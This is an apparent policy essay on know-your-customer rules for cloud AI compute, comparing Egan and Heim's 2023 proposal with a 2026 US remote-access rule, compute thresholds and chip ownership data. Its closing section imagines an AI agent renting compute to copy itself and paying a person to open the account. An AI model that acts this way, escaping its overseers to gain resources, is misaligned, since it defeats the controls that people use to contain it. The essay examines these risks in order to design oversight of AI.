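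The rule requires suppliers to get a licence to supply chips to a data centre if they know that it will give a "significant" amount of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that there are more than 20 such countries, including China. The rule does not make renting a chip an export. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), it narrows, but does not abandon, the position on cloud computing that BIS took in 2009 and reaffirmed in 2014.

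A data centre operator that takes on Chinese customers after its chips arrive needs its own licence. Operators already serving such customers have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get one. BIS will consider each application on its merits, so the rule is not a complete ban, but it is far broader than Egan and Heim's 2023 recommendation of a licence requirement only for companies on the Entity List.

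The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says in its opening summary that, as part of complying with the new control, data centres and chip exporters must perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on direct and indirect ownership. The control depends on "knowledge" at the time of the transaction, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In the export regulations, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and the government can infer knowledge when somebody deliberately avoids finding out.

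The new rule seems closer to liability for what a supplier knew, or chose not to learn, than to banking-style KYC. The 2024 draft specified which facts providers must collect, how long they must keep them and when they must report to the government. According to its summary, the new rule specifies what the checks must uncover and leaves the method to the company. A careful data centre will probably ask for much the same ownership documents as it would have under the draft, but a careless one might not, and the government may discover this only after the chips have been in use for months.

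The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. But the exemption depends on what the customer is computing, which Egan and Heim admitted a provider would find difficult to verify. A large Chinese social media company could rent chips for recommendations and also use them to train a language model. The data centre's operator would have to detect this from patterns of use or rely on what the customer told it.

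### What 12 million TPP amounts to

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a metric used in export controls. A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. An H100 processing 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s.

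At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s perform about 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second, or 9.5 × 10^24 in a year. They would need about two years and two months to match the compute used to train GPT-4, and ten and a half years to reach the 10^26 operations in Executive Order 14110. A Chinese company therefore reaches the new rule's limit with a cluster far too small to train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

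The paper's scheme would have measured the total compute that any customer used, whereas the 2026 rule limits the computing capacity available to customers of certain nationalities. Capacity is easier to measure because a data centre can calculate it from the number of chips and their published speed, without estimating utilisation or deciding when to start counting. The limit also covers companies that rent chips to run finished models, a use that Egan and Heim had left for later work.

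However, the rule does very little about the safety problem that prompted the paper. An American, British or Indian developer could rent 100,000 chips in the same building and train a dangerous model without triggering it. The rule also gives the government no information about what licensed or smaller customers are doing, which Egan and Heim had wanted before deciding whether further restrictions were necessary.

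A Chinese company might try to stay under the limit by renting 700 chips in each of several data centres. To address this, BIS adds together the capacity of "linked data centers", which share resources and balance work between them as a single system. Morrison Foerster advise operators with several sites to check whether theirs count as linked, and single out the threshold and the method of adding up capacity as subjects for comment. Orders split among separate companies with unconnected data centres are harder to deal with, because each company would see only one modest customer. Egan and Heim worried about split orders of this kind. BIS's summary of the due-diligence duty covers a company's own customers and doesn't mention comparing customer lists with other companies.

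The new rule also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights and its 10^26-operation test. By late November 2026, none of the federal measures that had counted a training run's total operations was in force.

The original gap has not fully closed, either. BIS aimed the rule at overseas data centres, and a company needs a licence only to export chips, re-export them or transfer them within a foreign country. An American company that buys chips for a data centre in Virginia does none of these, so it can apparently still rent them to a firm in Beijing, as it could in 2023, unless another restriction applies to that customer.

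## Whether the paper's assumptions still hold

Egan and Heim made assumptions about who supplies compute, who buys it and what buyers do with it. They named Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, Amazon and Oracle as leading providers, all rich enough to run customer checks. They cited an estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide had more than 10 megawatts of power, enough for a large training run. They said US technology leaders owned most of these. Nobody knew how many contained AI chips, and Egan and Heim hoped the scheme would help the government find out.

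### Who owns the chips now

Ownership of AI compute has become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The paper's list of compute providers includes all of them except Meta, which has no cloud business.

But the world's stock of AI compute has grown so much that a company with a tiny share of it can now host a frontier training run. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that all the chips together are about as fast as 20 million H100s. One per cent of that stock, running at 40% utilisation, would perform 10^26 operations in about 15 days. More companies would therefore probably need to run checks than the ownership figures suggest.

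Some compute providers are specialist GPU clouds, which mainly rent out AI chips. One of these, CoreWeave, supplies both OpenAI and Meta. Microsoft also rents capacity from such companies and rents it out to its own customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. The company running the machines may then know only that its customer is Microsoft. Egan and Heim wanted providers to look into subletting, but a rule would have to specify which company in the chain checks the developer.

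New providers can also come from outside the cloud business. SpaceX, which acquired the AI developer xAI, now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports.

Large American companies often build data centres abroad, and the proposal could still cover these because a duty on the owner would apply wherever the building is. Foreign-owned data centres are harder to reach, although the November 2026 rule puts conditions on them through the chips they buy. A few large American providers still make up most of the market, as the paper assumes, but a scheme that covered only those companies would leave plenty of places to train a dangerous model.

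### Developers that own their chips

A know-your-customer rule also presupposes that the provider and the customer are different companies. For many leading developers they aren't. Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2025 are:

| Developer | Compute used (H100-equivalents) | Main owner of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | Cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | Google |
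| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | Cloud companies |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | SpaceX |

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI together account for 52% of the compute used by the five developers. The estimates are uncertain, and Meta rents some of its chips, but a scheme limited to rentals would miss roughly half of this compute.

Egan and Heim partly addressed internal use by suggesting that large technology companies might also monitor and record it, though they said the idea needed more research. *Governing Through the Cloud*, the 2024 follow-up, says more firmly that an AI company should not be able to avoid the rules by classing its use as internal. But an identity check tells a provider nothing new when the customer is part of the same company, as Google DeepMind is part of Google. The useful part of the duty is reporting large training runs to the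 government, which developers can do themselves, as the 2023 executive order required.

Some providers also have a financial stake in the customers they would be checking. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, so each would profit from the success of a company it had to check. These customers also spend heavily on computing. Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure was almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Epoch AI's Josh You. A provider would be very reluctant to cut off a customer like that, or to send the government an unflattering report about it.

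The best defence is that the checks are most useful for an unfamiliar company that suddenly wants thousands of chips, and a provider is unlikely to own shares in such a company. The identities of famous developers like OpenAI are already known, but the government would need another source of information about them, such as the whistleblowers and spot checks that Egan and Heim also proposed.

### Training compute as a sign of danger

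Egan and Heim reasoned that more computation typically produces a more capable model, so dangerous new capabilities would most likely appear in the largest training runs. They knew that some small, specialised models had already raised concerns about chemical and biological weapons, but they left those models to other safeguards.

The larger difficulty is that developers need less and less compute to reach the same capability. To address this, Egan and Heim proposed a "dynamic" threshold that the government could lower. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Three years at that rate is a 216-fold improvement, so a threshold that began at 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023 would have to fall to about 9 × 10^22 FLOP to keep covering models as capable as GPT-4.

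At 40% utilisation, 90 H100s would reach that figure in a month. At $2 per chip-hour, this would cost about $130,000, compared with $28 million for the original threshold. A university department or a medium-sized company can spend $130,000 on computing, so a threshold that low would cover ordinary customers too.

The scheme probably wouldn't need to cover models that only match GPT-4, though. Egan and Heim also proposed letting the government raise the threshold as society became better at handling a given capability, and checks at cloud companies can no longer contain GPT-4's capabilities. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by only four months since January 2026. The scheme is worth having only if it covers the newest capabilities, so the compute needed for those matters more than the compute needed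 to match GPT-4.

Capable models may take less compute to train than most people thought. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published in December 2026 by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gives data on how the company's models had improved. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, said that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss capable models. Since June the company has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers' models, according to the Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家) in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

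This is bad for the threshold in the 2023 executive order but fairly good for the paper. Egan and Heim suggested starting at about GPT-4's training compute, roughly a fifth of the order's threshold. Anthropic's figure is about half of GPT-4's training compute. A customer would need about 3,250 H100s for 90 days to reach it, which would cost about $14 million, so a threshold at that level would still leave ordinary customers alone. Restricting the rule to large developers would exempt even more customers, although a cloud company could apply that restriction only after finding out who the customer was.

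The pseudonymous LessWrong user backslashN was less relaxed about the news. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called it bad for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute, because clusters too small to attract monitoring might soon be large enough to be dangerous. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need, and that a statement about "most" Claude models is consistent with the strongest ones having used more than 10^26. That seems right, and it leaves the paper's assumption weaker than it was in 2023 but not refuted.

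Even if the largest training runs produce the most dangerous models first, the government may not get much warning. The best open-weight model in October 2026 was 6–7 months behind the closed frontier in cyber capabilities, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The government would have about that long to prepare before anyone could download a comparable model instead of training one.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, prefer compute to direct model tests as the trigger, because tests for dangerous capabilities can miss dangers that nobody has thought of. They would use broad capability tests to adjust the compute threshold. Regulators could lower it when a model reached a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best. This gives Egan and Heim's periodic review a method it lacked. But regulators would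 also have to keep updating the level of performance, or the threshold would again fall towards the level of the $130,000 customer.

### Customers far above or below the threshold

Egan and Heim expected almost every customer to use either much less compute than the threshold or much more, because frontier models cost so much and so few companies build them. This is even more true now at the top of the market. In a single quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent about 350 times the $28 million that 2 × 10^25 FLOP would cost at $2 per chip-hour. In all of 2023, it spent $433 million.

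OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. Google and Meta use a great deal to choose advertisements and posts, mostly on their own chips, but cloud companies also have many customers that use AI without developing frontier models. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, so more of these customers will probably cross any fixed threshold.

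As Egan and Heim's paper acknowledged, a customer's total compute use is a poor guide to the size of its final model because some of it goes to experiments. Developers also use compute to produce artificial training data and models they never release. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* explains that the final run can therefore cost far less than the model's whole development. The analysis drew on the stock-market filings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, and Epoch AI had earlier found the same pattern at OpenAI. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, a customer could cross the threshold through hundreds of small experiments.

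A company could also cross the threshold by serving a popular product. The paper set aside inference, the running of a finished model, but OpenAI split its 2025 compute about equally between research and inference. If half of its chips at the end of that year were serving users at 40% utilisation, those chips would have performed more than 2 × 10^25 FLOP every 16 hours.

Reinforcement learning makes training a model harder to distinguish from running it. A developer has the model attempt many problems, grades the answers and adjusts the model to make successful answers more likely. Generating those attempts is the same kind of computation as answering a user, but it is part of training and can make the model much more capable.

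In Kaplan's data, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. These comparisons are rough, because the companies measure loss on different data and the test conditions varied.

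Kaplan warned that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning. The paper's method avoids this by counting every chip-hour a customer rents, whatever the chips are used for. The disadvantage is that it also counts chip-hours used for ordinary service to users.

A compute threshold also catches companies that are running a chatbot rather than training a model. This is acceptable for an identity check, because such a company only has to show its documents once and can then carry on. It becomes a problem when the government uses the same threshold to require a licence or impose a ban, because regulators then need to know whether the customer was training a model.

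People who want to make that distinction reliably now tend to ask the developer. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that each AI company keep a database of all its workloads, recording each job's chip-hours and whether it was for research or for serving customers. They concede that their basic method would not withstand determined cheating, but argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the company publish how it allocates its compute. Both proposals depend on information that a cloud provider doesn't normally have.

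The single large order for connected chips that was meant to alert the provider may also become less common. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Google DeepMind research in which models trained across separate groups of chips performed comparably to conventionally trained models, with a hundredth of the usual communication capacity between the groups. Developers will probably still prefer one big cluster when they can get it, but someone trying to avoid detection has less need for one than in 2023.

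### Oversight without reading customers' data

Egan and Heim held that a provider could learn enough from its own records without opening customers' files. *Governing Through the Cloud* built on this idea to propose a larger role for providers. They would protect models from theft, keep records of who used how much compute, verify some facts about customers and their work, and refuse service to those who broke the rules. The paper compared providers to airlines, which keep records of their passengers, check identities and sometimes deny boarding.

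The follow-up also recommended extending the 2023 executive order's reporting duty to American customers who use compute on a frontier scale. Its method for classifying workloads was meant to help providers determine whether a customer was training a large model. But Heim, Egan and their co-authors accepted that a provider could not find out what data a customer had trained on, or whether the customer had run a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. They hoped that confidential computing would eventually let customers prove such things without revealing anything else.

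These blind spots matter more now that the amount of compute is a weaker guide to what a model can do. Anthropic would rather have independent evaluators, with access to a developer's internal processes, examine the developer's finished models, the models' ability to escape monitoring, and how much of the development work AI does. A cloud company can't do any of that from billing records, but it can tell a regulator which companies the evaluators should visit, including ones that have not volunteered. That role is more modest than the one the follow-up paper gave providers, but close to what Egan and Heim originally had in mind.

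Others have proposed much stricter uses of customer checks. Al Ramiah and colleagues want a global "Compute Pause Button" that could stop training runs above a set size. Providers would give large amounts of compute only to verified and approved users, and would have to confirm that each project complied with safety regulations. Under Egan and Heim's proposal, most customers could continue once they had identified themselves, but a pause would require providers to turn away even honest customers.

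Customer checks alone could not enforce such a pause, because they do not cover developers that own their data centres. The proposal therefore adds a worldwide register of chip production, records of who holds each chip, and hardware that shuts down when it reaches a compute limit. Much of this does not exist yet. As evidence that governments can enforce customer checks, the proposal cites the US Treasury's $1.3 billion fine against TD Bank in 2024 for failures in its KYC procedures. The case also shows that a large, closely regulated bank can get those procedures badly wrong.

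Company owners have also become harder to check. An interim rule from FinCEN in March 2025 exempted American companies from reporting their owners, and the Treasury made the exemption permanent in August 2026. Egan and Heim were counting on those reports. In 2023 they noted that other countries in the Financial Action Task Force were adopting similar disclosure rules. A provider may therefore find it easier to verify the owners of a foreign company than of a Delaware one, and a Chinese buyer who wanted to hide could set up a company in Delaware.

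### AI agents as customers

In a footnote, Egan and Heim raised the possibility that a customer might be an AI model, which could try to acquire more compute to replicate itself, much as a computer worm copies itself from machine to machine. They wanted providers to make sure that anyone renting compute was a legitimate legal entity, so that a rogue system could not open an account.

The scheme's high threshold would do little about this. Running a copy of a model takes far less compute than training one, so an AI agent could rent what it needed without reaching the threshold for full checks. The light checks that Egan and Heim suggested for smaller accounts would be more useful, but they would have relied on the 2021 order, which covered only foreigners. On this point the January 2024 draft rule was better than the paper's main proposal, because in practice it would have made providers ask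 every new customer for some proof of identity.

An AI agent might still persuade or pay someone to open the account for it, but the provider would then at least have the name of a person investigators could question.
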